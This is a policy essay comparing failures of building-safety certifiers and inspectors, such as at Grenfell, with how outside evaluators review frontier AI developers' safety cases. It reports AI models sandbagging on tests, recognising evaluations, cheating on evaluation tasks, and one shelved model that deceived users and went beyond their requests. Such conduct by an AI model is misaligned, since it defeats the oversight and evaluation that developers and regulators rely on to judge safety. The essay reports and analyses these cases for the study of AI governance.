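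UKAS was hardly tougher after the fire. In July 2017 its assessors examined the BBA's certificate for the type of panel used on Grenfell and demanded only two corrections, one about the panel's use on tall buildings and the other about the manufacturer's change of name. The BBA was already making both. The assessors did not notice that the fire evidence covered only riveted panels, not the cassettes used on the tower.

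The lead assessor had worked for the BBA until 2012. In its single review of the scheme in 2009, UKAS had examined his work there on a cladding product. UKAS allowed the appointment because its policy required a gap of only two years. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry called the decision unwise because the assessment covered years when he had been a BBA employee.

In May 2021 another assessor, John Leadbeater, found weaknesses in BRE's documents and internal audits and wrote that there might be grounds for suspension if they recurred. BRE objected. UKAS replaced his report with a milder one without consulting him, then withdrew the milder report and deferred the issues to the next routine assessment. Leadbeater carried out that assessment and again made numerous adverse findings.

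This looks like deference, but it is hard to say how much the fees contributed to it. No rival accreditor could take the BBA's business, but accreditation was voluntary, so an unhappy certifier could leave. UKAS's only sanctions were to suspend or withdraw accreditation, and it did not publish its reasons when it did so. The Inquiry blamed too much trust and too few powers, and both problems would have remained if taxpayers had funded UKAS.

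### Two kinds of building inspector

The council's building control department received the application for Grenfell's refurbishment in August 2014. The drawings came nearly two months later and did not show what type of cladding panel or insulation the builders would use. John Hoban, the surveyor in charge, accepted at the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that he should have rejected the application. He had not done so because he was trying to "work with" the applicant.

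In November the council's fire engineer advised that the department could not approve the proposals without more information about the smoke ventilation. About a week later, Hoban told the architects that a formal decision would follow shortly. He said he had approved the plans subject to conditions, but the council had no record of any conditions and there is no evidence that it ever sent the decision.

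Hoban had more than 25 years' experience at the council, and there is no suggestion that he gained anything from approving the wall. He was overworked, and did not visit the site between 15 May and 17 August 2015, while the cladding was going up. More staff would have helped with that. But he also said he wasn't qualified to interpret test evidence, a skill his manager considered a basic part of the job and therefore did not teach. Even with more time, he might have accepted the same misleading certificates.

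The clearest evidence of capture comes from the National House Building Council (NHBC), which played no part in the Grenfell project. NHBC was a large private provider of building control that competed with councils for builders' business, and it knew that Kingspan's K15 foam was combustible. On 16 June 2014 it told Kingspan that it had no remaining basis for accepting K15 on tall buildings and gave the company two weeks to produce better evidence. The deadline passed and NHBC kept accepting K15. John Lewis, a fire engineer there, later explained that a refusal would have caused an uproar in the industry. He also thought it would have been futile, because council inspectors would have accepted K15 based on LABC's certificate.

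In February 2015 NHBC finally demanded proof that walls with K15 complied, and Kingspan threatened to sue. NHBC still accepted K15 for projects notified before January 2014, although Lewis agreed that it had been just as combustible then. NHBC's board decided not to tell earlier customers that their tall buildings contained combustible insulation.

In July 2016 NHBC went further and published a list of common walls that its inspectors could approve without a separate study of each building. The list allowed both K15 and RS5000 behind some aluminium composite panels, although NHBC knew of no full-scale test of a wall with such panels. NHBC presented the list at a conference on 7 July, the day the council issued Grenfell's completion certificate. Lewis agreed at the Grenfell Tower Inquiry that NHBC should never have produced it.

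Training would not have fixed this, because NHBC's managers knew about the danger and had commercial reasons not to act. The Inquiry sees an "irreconcilable tension" between regulation and commerce in such a system. But Hoban, a public employee, also wanted to "work with" the applicant. The Inquiry found that many people in construction, including inspectors, saw building control as a service to applicants. Competition with private inspectors may have encouraged this attitude in councils, but ending the competition would not automatically change it.

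### Ministers and officials

The government department responsible for the regulations could have corrected most of these failures. A parliamentary committee warned it about cladding in 1999, and from 2012 it received more warnings about foams and plastic-cored panels. But the department did not expect its building regulations team to check whether anyone was following the rules, and gave the team too few resources to keep the guidance up to date. Matters of life and death depended largely on the judgment of one relatively junior official.

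A coroner recommended changes after an earlier fatal fire, at Lakanal House in London, but ministers' drive to cut regulation then dominated the department's thinking. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, officials ignored, delayed or disregarded "even matters affecting the safety of life".

This was mainly a political choice, and the industry did not always support it. For example, anyone could offer to assess a building's fire risks, however little they knew. From 2009 the government's own fire adviser and others called for regulation of these assessors, and the fire sector's professional bodies largely agreed on what was needed, but in 2013 the minister preferred voluntary schemes. The sector did not get what it asked for, which is evidence against regulatory capture.

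| Checker | Who paid it | Main reasons it failed | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand's private certifiers | The developer, who also chose them | Commercial conflict and incompetence | Assigning certifiers; training and proper vetting |
| BRE | Manufacturers; government for research | Capture through familiarity; poor management | Full test records; a duty to report dangers |
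| BBA | Manufacturers | Commercial conflict and incompetence | Neutral payment and fire experts, together |
| LABC | Manufacturers | Mostly incompetence | Qualified assessors; a duty to answer warnings |
| UKAS | The bodies it accredited | Excessive trust and weak powers | Surprise visits; compulsory accreditation |
| Council building control | The applicant, through a fee | Incompetence, overwork and a service culture | More staff, training and specialist support |
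| NHBC | Builders | Capture and commercial conflict | Ending the builder's choice of inspector |
| Government department | Taxpayers | Political choice and neglect | A legal duty to monitor the system |

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The building inquiries could not show what would have happened if someone else had chosen and paid the checkers. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) tested this with environmental auditors in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The Indian state of Gujarat required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly outside audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

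The researchers worked with the state regulator to move about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, to a new system for two years. Under this system, a plant could not choose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then revisited some of the plants and repeated a sample of the measurements, which is called back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

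Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when 59% actually did. False readings tended to fall just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, roughly a fifth of the typical variation between plants.

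Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one. They evidently knew how to measure smoke, so incompetence can't explain the difference. This is much better evidence of a commercial conflict of interest than anything in the building inquiries.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without the back-checks. Checking a smoke reading is also easier than judging a safety argument, because a second technician can repeat the measurement. Some building tests can be repeated too. If a second laboratory had built Celotex's test wall from the published description, it would have left out the hidden boards, and the wall might well have failed. But nobody can check a forecast that a tower's residents will be safe indoors during a fire by repeating a measurement.

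### Who pays AI evaluators, and who lets them in

METR, a Californian non-profit, tests whether AI models can carry out long tasks and evade human control. It relies on donations and has a policy of not taking payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This largely removes the conflict of interest that the BBA had. But METR still needs developers to give it access to unreleased models, and they decide how long it may test a model and what else it may see.

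The terms of access can also limit what an evaluator publishes. In its August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR disclosed that it had worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. In the building industry, client confidentiality kept fire test results from NHBC. When NHBC asked BRE about Kingspan's latest tests in November 2014, BRE would not answer, so NHBC had to infer from the lack of a certificate of success that at least one wall had failed.

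Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, depends on developers for early access. Developers sometimes publish evaluators' criticism. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4, for example, included Apollo's advice not to release an early version of the model. But Anthropic chose to invite Apollo and to publish its advice, and another developer could choose to do neither.

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. Neither started with a legal right to test models. The American body gained access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through voluntary agreements in August 2024. The draft SAFE AI Act would instead put government evaluators inside the companies.

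Public evaluators are more exposed to pressure from politicians than from customers. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. When the department gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, the Commerce Secretary described the change as a move away from regulation. A year later, the department put export controls on two Anthropic models. Neither decision shows that CAISI's scientists distorted their findings, but evaluators who report to a department whose political aims change need protection to publish unwelcome results.

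People also move between developers and evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, started the organisation that METR grew out of and later led safety work at CAISI's predecessor. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became chief scientist of the UK institute. These moves do not prove bias, and an evaluator that refused to hire from developers might, like the BBA, have nobody who understood what it was certifying. A more practical rule would prevent evaluators' staff from reviewing work done at a developer while they were employed there, which UKAS's two-year gap failed to do. Former employees may also own shares in the developer, which they should have to disclose.

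Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, developers would hire their own compliance auditors, which would recreate part of the BBA's conflict of interest. The main protection against this conflict among the licensed verifiers of the largest developers is the threat of losing their licence. UKAS had a similar power over the BBA and does not appear to have considered using it even after Grenfell, so the threat works only if the licensing body is willing to investigate.

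Congress could instead follow Gujarat's example and direct the Commerce Department to assign verifiers at random, pay them from a levy on developers, and have a second verifier repeat some of the tests. This would suit measurable claims, such as how many dangerous requests a filter blocks. It would work less well if only two or three verifiers were competent to examine a frontier model, since each would soon know every developer and might hope to work for one of them.

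### Does reputation keep evaluators honest?

Defenders of private evaluation can reply that an evaluator depends almost entirely on its credibility. If METR called a model harmless and users then found an obvious danger, researchers and donors would notice. Published reports also let other experts criticise the methods. This argument is fairly strong for METR, because its income depends on people who want accurate results.

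Reputation is a weaker check on an evaluator when its customers are the companies it evaluates. In Gujarat, a plant choosing an auditor could value a reputation for leniency. BRE and the BBA had excellent reputations in construction for years while producing misleading documents. Most readers could not discover the errors without a fire, and a certifier could ignore the few who found them, as LABC ignored the warnings about K15.

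Publication does not solve this if the developer can influence what the report contains. BRE truthfully stated that the 2007 wall had failed, but left out what a buyer of K15 most needed to know. Evaluators should therefore state in their reports what the developer withheld, whether the developer could change the text, and who paid. Even then, some errors will damage an evaluator's reputation much sooner than others. If users get past a model's filter the day after release, the evaluator who praised the filter will be embarrassed immediately, but an evaluator who badly underestimates the chance of a rare catastrophe may keep a good reputation for years.

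## What outside reviewers found in AI developers' safety arguments

Google DeepMind's safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably the best test so far of whether AI developers write weak safety arguments and whether outsiders can tell. The case, published in 2025, claimed that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. Six outsiders examined the case and found important gaps, which they reported in April 2026 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

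### The argument's two branches

In the first branch, DeepMind claims that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and the circumstances it is operating in. DeepMind supports this claim with published research and its own analysis of possible threats.

The second branch of the argument is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two abilities. The evidence is a set of tests on simpler stand-in tasks. If both branches are right, the model cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

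This structure means DeepMind doesn't have to prove that Gemini has good aims, which would be much harder. It also seems to offer two layers of protection, but one fault could spoil both sets of tests, such as the model deliberately doing badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Gemini lacks the stealth and 90% sure that it lacks the awareness. The chance that it has both abilities is 1% if the two doubts are unrelated, but could be as high as 10% if they share a cause. The reviewers noted that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging.

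The first branch matters even more, because if a model can cause severe harm without one of these abilities, the argument fails even when the test results in the second branch are good.

### How the review worked

The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the case for three months, which came to about four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers otherwise relied on public documents.

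The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, an approach taken from Nancy Leveson, whose main objection to safety cases is confirmation bias. They first read DeepMind's safety case separately so they would not influence one another. They then analysed its scope and logic, worked out how harm might occur, weighed the evidence, and wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that DeepMind's reasoning did not justify deployment.

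Robin Bloomfield, a member of the team, had helped create the method they used, so the team's favorable view of it deserves some caution. Their criticisms of the case are easier to trust because anyone can check them against what DeepMind published.

### Missing definitions

DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left society to decide which ones qualify. The reviewers thought that, without a consensus in society, DeepMind had to state what scale of harm it meant. They used their own definition of a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

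The case also did not make clear which system it covered. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" could mean the language model alone or the model with tools, long-term memory and filters. DeepMind stated that the case applied to "internal deployment" but not which teams would use the model, for what, or under what supervision. These details affect the risk because Google has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. A model that summarises documents for one research team can do far less damage than one that helps to change the code of a browser used around the world. A building inspector would have the same trouble judging a wall without knowing the type of building.

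The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding to deploy Gemini 2.5 or had written it only as research, but they judged it by the standard for a deployment decision. That standard is rather harsh for a research exercise, where a researcher can reasonably leave out which teams will use a model, but the omissions are serious if DeepMind relied on the case.

### CrowdStrike and Knight Capital

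A key premise in the first branch is that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its support for this as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph. In it, DeepMind asserted that company oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their company, and inferred that an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. The reviewers called this an intuitive analogy.

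The reviewers cited two accidents in response. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with losses estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither accident required stealth, because in both cases someone with access to an important system made a mistake that the ordinary controls did not catch.

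By the reviewers' definition, only CrowdStrike counts as severe, because Knight Capital's losses were less than half of $1 billion and nobody died. But one counterexample is enough to refute the premise as DeepMind worded it. DeepMind could narrow the premise to deliberate harm, arguing that people who intend damage behave differently from people who make mistakes. It would then need evidence about how well oversight stops deliberate harm, which the case does not provide.

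The reviewers also doubted that AI systems resemble employees closely enough for the analogy to work. An AI system can work much faster than a person and produce more than people can realistically check. Many copies of it may also make the same mistake at once.

### What the tests supported

Outside reviewers found that DeepMind's test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed. The results gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked such stealth in real use. The reviewers reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. Insulation manufacturers similarly relied on results from a test wall to make claims about their customers' walls, but unlike DeepMind, they did not describe their tests openly.

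DeepMind is trying to improve some of the abilities that would undermine the case, because they also make a model more useful. The reviewers wanted the case to state what behaviour would invalidate it. The EU's Code of Practice now requires something close to this in a developer's Model Report.

DeepMind itself listed several defeaters, or reasons the safety case might fail, and stated that the case would hold in the near future despite them. It did not estimate how likely the defeaters were or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

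*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also praises DeepMind's argument as clearly presented and its tests as thoughtful, and commends the company for releasing the tests publicly. The reviewers thought the case was more explicit about its structure and some of its weak points than most published justifications. They regarded its gaps as typical of the field.

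The review shows only that DeepMind's argument did not establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro was safe, not that the model was dangerous. It is still encouraging for supporters of safety cases, because a part-time team with almost no inside information found the main weaknesses, some of them very early. The reviewers noted that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing material. A regulator with the power to refuse a case could do the same, as HSE did with offshore operators.

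### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Readers of a published safety case cannot see what the developer left out. METR, the donor-funded evaluator, has had more access to Anthropic's arguments than those readers have. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, after seeing drafts with and without the passages Anthropic wanted to keep private.

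METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again shared the private passages, along with a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". It rated 15 claims, including that one, and agreed with ten, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. It also found significant problems in the reasoning behind seven of the 15.

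METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's assessment. METR thought the model might recognise artificial tests, which would make good behaviour in them less informative. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Among the model's faults, METR listed cheating on METR's own tasks in 19 runs, compared with five for the previous model, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

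Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. One significant issue was that Anthropic had assumed bad goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, when earlier stages of training could plausibly produce them too. The other was that Anthropic had not described clearly enough, ideally in testable terms, which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage.

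Anthropic settled other doubts by answering METR privately. It had scanned its training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. It added that staff had looked over the failures and found nothing more worrying there than in the rest. METR downgraded its objection in response. But Anthropic also disclosed methodological problems in one of its experiments, which made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in others.

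### The survey of 16 employees

METR's most serious criticism concerned Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The model had done so well on most of the relevant tests that those tests could no longer show its limits. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 employees whether modest improvements to the software around the model could turn it into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

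The survey's lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so all 16 employees could have put the chance at 40% and still been recorded as unanimously answering "unlikely".

Anthropic asked employees whether its model met a risk threshold. At first, three answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the employees whose answers had implied a lower risk. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

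No outside reader could have discovered the missing answer from Anthropic's summary. METR also missed it, writing in its March review that all five changed their answers. But a careful reader with no access could have objected to a survey of 16 people that treated 1% and 49% as the same answer.

METR also thought Anthropic had considered too narrow a danger, because progress could speed up dramatically without full automation if AI ran all the experiments and people only chose the research direction.

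METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but considered its evidence inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of such automation. A long record without disaster had also reassured the Nimrod's owners. A reviewer deciding whether to allow a release would not have evidence from public use.

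### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) organises its argument about misaligned models around eight main claims and includes a section on limitations. One limitation is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, a problem METR had complained about in March.

METR reviewed two parts of Anthropic's Risk Report with very different access. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review relatively lightweight. For the part on automated research, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible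 that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

That disagreement matters in practice because a threshold is useful only if somebody notices when a model crosses it. METR published its view on 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing.

Anthropic has also become less confident, raising its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It cited incidents it had recently disclosed, in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The new rating covers later models than Opus 4.6, so it does not show that METR was wrong to agree in March. But one of METR's main worries was misbehaviour that the developer's assessment had not caught.

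### Does the person who signs understand the case?

Even if a reviewer finds every flaw in a safety case, the executive who approves the release may not understand any of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this is becoming more likely. A good safety case used to be enough evidence that its writers understood the system. Now developers work under great time pressure, and AI can draft a document that seems coherent even if nobody involved understands it.

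Under one proposal, the decision-maker would sign a personal statement, which is a small safety case, claiming that they understand enough to make the decision. The statement would cover the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision itself, and the choice of how to frame that decision. For each, the person would have to show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. For example, a manager might have to predict which parts of the argument would fail if the company connected the model to its email system. The person would also have to list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

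The researchers tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their code. They used DeepMind's case as source material. They devised tests of understanding, but nobody has taken them yet, so it is unclear whether the tests would distinguish a manager who understands from one who has rehearsed. The exercise also showed that a company like this needs a safety case for the AI model before it can write one for its robots, but frontier developers do not supply them.

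Such tests would probably have caught QinetiQ, which signed off the Nimrod aircraft's safety case without reading it, but not the National House Building Council, which kept accepting K15 insulation even though it understood the problem with it.

Anthropic's August report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. An AI reviewer may well spot errors that tired employees miss. But Claude's approval is weak evidence that people can trust Claude, and it doesn't help the people in charge understand the safety argument.

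*Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends starting the safety case during development. This would help because people who have used an argument to make design choices are more likely to understand it than people who receive the finished version a week before launch. A related criticism, in one of the three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument, is that tests of a finished product are not enough without evidence about how the organisation built it and manages its risks.

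### When OpenAI shelved a model

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, the model had shown high levels of deception. It had also gone beyond what users asked without checking back for directions. The decision contradicts the critics' prediction that a developer with a model ready to sell will find an argument for selling it.

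Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive for OpenAI. The company had planned to launch the model in October, and CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says it was to appear in both ChatGPT and the coding product Codex. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that people expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

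OpenAI's decision shows that a company's own standard can block a release, even in a very competitive market. Kingspan, by contrast, kept selling its foam after a disastrous fire test. But the decision reveals little about the quality of OpenAI's safety arguments, because its researchers found the problem by testing the model, and the company did not then try to argue that the model was safe. Outsiders also can't tell from the announcement how far the model fell short, or whether earlier models had passed only narrowly. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it.

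### How much work would it take to review every release?

The DeepMind review took four person-months to produce one round of comments on one argument about one type of risk. This gives a rough basis for estimating how much staff time a regulator would need.

Anthropic's recent releases suggest how often a regulator would have to repeat this. METR (2026) published its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, followed by evaluations of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. The average gap was 11 weeks, which works out to nearly five releases a year from this line of models alone. The table assumes that five developers each make five major releases a year. The EU's Code requires developers to consider at least four risks, so most rows assume four safety cases per release.

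| Assumption | Cases a year | Full-time reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| One case per release, one round of comments | 25 | 8 |
| Four cases per release, one round | 100 | 33 |
| Four cases per release, with a second round taking half as long | 100 | 50 |
| The same two rounds, if familiarity with the previous model halves the work | 100 | 25 |

These numbers leave out managers, lawyers and anyone who repeats the developers' tests. They could also be too low because the DeepMind reviewers read only a short public document, whereas a regulator would have to examine private data and attend more meetings. Even doubling the highest figure gives 100 people, less than half the 226 who worked in HSE's offshore division in 1992. A government could easily afford 100 people, but it might struggle to find that many who understand both safety engineering and frontier AI and do not already work for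 a developer.

Time is the harder constraint. The DeepMind review lasted three months, slightly longer than the average gap between Anthropic's releases. METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report took three weeks from receiving the draft to submitting the final text. Its review of the section on automated research took more than seven weeks, and by the time it finished, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the review did not cover.

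Before Mythos 5.1 came out, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days. To fit four person-months of work into ten business days, a regulator would need eight people working full-time on each case, or 32 for a release with four cases. It would need twice as many if two developers released models in the same two weeks. Adding people helps only up to a point, because reviewers have to read the case before they can discuss it, and the developer needs time to answer.

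The other way to gain time is to start earlier. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before publishing them. But it had examined an early snapshot of the model, so early reviews like this one also need a check that the findings still apply to the released version.

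## What the repairs to building regulation achieved and cost

New Zealand and England both kept their performance-based codes. New Zealand still requires "adequate" resistance to moisture, and English walls must still "adequately resist the spread of fire". Both governments instead changed the detailed rules under those requirements, what evidence builders must produce, who checks it and what the penalties are.

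| Repair | When it took effect | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller acceptable solution for moisture in New Zealand | From 2004 | Rule |
| Accreditation of New Zealand's councils to approve buildings | After the 2004 Act | Checker |
| Licences for New Zealand's builders and designers | 2007; compulsory for key work from 2012 | Competence, and penalty through loss of the licence |
| Ban on combustible materials in the walls of tall English residential buildings | 2018 | Rule |
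| Official approval of tall English residential buildings before work starts and before anyone moves in | 2023 | Evidence and checker |
| Named people with legal duties for English building work | 2023 | Penalty, by settling who answers for a fault |
| Official assessment of safety case reports for occupied English towers | 2024 | Evidence and checker |

### New Zealand after 2004

The Building Act 2004 abolished the Building Industry Authority and moved its work into a government department. Councils could keep approving buildings only if outside assessors accredited them as having competent staff and sound procedures. Private firms could apply for accreditation too, but they had to prove that they could cover the cost of their mistakes. Nearly all the work went back to councils, and developers could no longer take doubtful designs to a private certifier.

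Since March 2012, only licensed practitioners may carry out or supervise work on the structure or weathertightness of a house. A disciplinary board can cancel a licence, so a careless builder can now lose the right to do this work unsupervised, even if their company no longer exists to be sued.

The most direct repair was to the acceptable solution for external moisture. A designer now scores each face of a house for wind, number of storeys, width of eaves, junctions between roof and wall, complexity of shape, and decks. As the score rises, fewer claddings can be used without a drained cavity behind them. Above 20 points, the design falls outside the acceptable solution. The Mediterranean-style houses of the 1990s would have scored high on several of these factors. The government also brought back treated timber for framing. An official can check all of this on the drawings, before any damage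 occurs.

It is harder to tell how much the regulatory repairs reduced the damage. Studies cited by BRANZ found that newer houses still leaked, but a cavity and treated timber are meant to let a wall leak a little without rotting, so counting leaks could miss most of the benefit. A better test would be to compare repair bills for houses built before and after 2004 when they had reached the same age.

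Councils also became more cautious. They had paid for many leaky homes after the builders went bust, and a council that approves an unfamiliar product takes on a risk for no reward. In 2022 New Zealand's Commerce Commission, which promotes competition, found that the system led designers, builders and councils to favour familiar products over new or competing ones. As a result, builders made less use of the flexibility that the law still allowed.

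The government has since loosened the system. A 2025 law makes it easier to use building products that meet recognised overseas standards. Since January 2026, an owner can build a simple, single-storey house of up to 70 square metres without a building consent, as long as licensed people do or supervise the work. Ministers also proposed letting plumbers, drainlayers and some building firms certify their own work.

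The exemption for small houses fits the evidence fairly well, because builders who used simple, proven designs mostly avoided the leaks of the 1990s. Overseas claddings need more care, because an overseas certificate is weak evidence that a cladding will work on a New Zealand wall unless somebody also checks the junctions.

### Hackitt's diagnosis and the ban on combustible walls

Judith Hackitt's review of England's building regulations, which ended in May 2018, found that people in the industry did not know the regulations and guidance, or were indifferent to quality and safety. It also found that responsibilities were unclear and that regulators lacked adequate powers. The Building Safety Regulator (BSR), which Parliament created on her recommendation, summarised her findings this way in written evidence to a House of Lords committee in 2025.

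Hackitt wanted to keep outcome-based rules and make the people who build and own towers prove that they had complied. She did not recommend banning combustible cladding, but the government banned it anyway through Regulation 7(2), which took effect in December 2018. In 2022 the government extended the ban to hotels and hostels. It also barred panels with a plain polyethylene core from new walls of any height.

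The ban repaired the rule where the old guidance had been weakest. But it also keeps structural timber out of the external walls of tall blocks of flats, even if a designer could show that a particular wall would be safe.

A ban that applies only to new work does not remove unsafe cladding from existing buildings. At the end of 2025, more than eight years after the Grenfell fire, government repair programmes included 4,126 residential buildings over 11 metres with unsafe cladding, according to the housing ministry's progress report, *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report* (MHCLG, 2026). Work was complete on 36% of them and under way on another 17%.

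### Approval before building and before moving in

The Building Safety Act 2022 made larger changes to who checks a building and when. Its strictest regime applies to "higher-risk" buildings. A residential building falls into this category if it contains at least two homes and either has at least seven storeys or is at least 18 metres tall. Since October 2023, the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) has been the only building control authority for higher-risk buildings in England, so their developers can no longer choose an inspector.

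A project passes three "gateways". At the first, the planning stage, fire safety specialists advise the local council. At the second, the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) must approve the design before building work starts, whereas under the old system a builder could begin without waiting for approval. The builder then has to assess the effect of every change made before the third gateway. There, BSR checks the finished building, and nobody may move into a new tower until it issues a completion certificate.

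The Act also led to legal duties for the client, the principal designer and the principal contractor, whereas at Grenfell each firm had assumed that another was checking the wall. Once people live in a building, a "principal accountable person", usually the owner or a management company, is responsible for its safety.

The functional requirements stayed much the same. BSR says only the procedures for showing compliance changed, so its early experience is a useful test of what happens when a stricter reviewer applies an old standard.

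The planning stage shows how a specific rule can help. HSE objected to 57% of the relevant applications in 2022, mostly because of designs with a single staircase. New guidance then set an expectation of at least two staircases in tall residential blocks, and by 2024 the objection rate had fallen to 17%. BSR attributes the fall to both the guidance and better thinking by designers.

BSR also tested building inspectors. About 3,000 took a competence assessment, and 70% proved competent at the level they had expected. In May 2024 one private inspection firm, AIS, collapsed, and another, Assent, failed to register with BSR. BSR had to take on 50 partly or nearly finished towers at once, with years of inspection records missing. In one newly completed building from the older system, a London Fire Brigade engineer found multiple failures in the fire safety systems. BSR refused to let anyone move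 in until the developer had fixed them.

### Did strict review stall housebuilding?

By law, BSR has 12 weeks to decide on a new tower and eight weeks for work on an existing one, but many applicants waited up to a year. In a House of Lords debate (Parallel Parliament, *Grand Committee*, 2026), BSR's chair, Lord Roe, said that about 33,000 homes were stuck in the queue when he took over in July 2025, and that the effect on housing starts in London had been disproportionate. The national effect was smaller. In August 2025, the new towers in BSR's system contained 36,929 homes, about 2.5% of the 1.5 million that the government wanted built during the Parliament.

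The delays also kept people in dangerous buildings. Opening the same debate, Baroness Taylor, who had chaired the Lords committee's inquiry into BSR, described a leaseholder whose building had needed work since 2019 and whose application was then held up. She called BSR's performance "entirely unacceptable" (Westminster Brief, *The Building Safety Regulator*, 2026).

BSR replied that many applications were poor. It had rejected 40% of gateway 2 applications before any technical assessment, often because they lacked basic information the law required. Some applicants could not show how they had designed a building to avoid collapse. Others submitted computer models in which smoke flowed into the fire exits. Taylor accepted that this reflected badly on the industry, but thought it unreasonable to expect applicants to meet a standard when nobody had explained what a successful application looked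 like.

Both sides were partly right, and BSR's later reforms help show how much of the delay it caused itself. It originally borrowed inspectors, fire specialists and engineers from other bodies for each application, and took five or six weeks to assemble a team. In August 2025 it set up an Innovation Unit with its own specialists, who talked to applicants more. Specification Online's *Building control approvals at 82% as BSR continues to streamline assessments* (2026) reports that the unit's approval rate rose from 39% to 91% in a year, while the median time to approval fell from 43 weeks to 22. The functional requirements did not change during this time, so strict standards alone can't explain the earlier delays.

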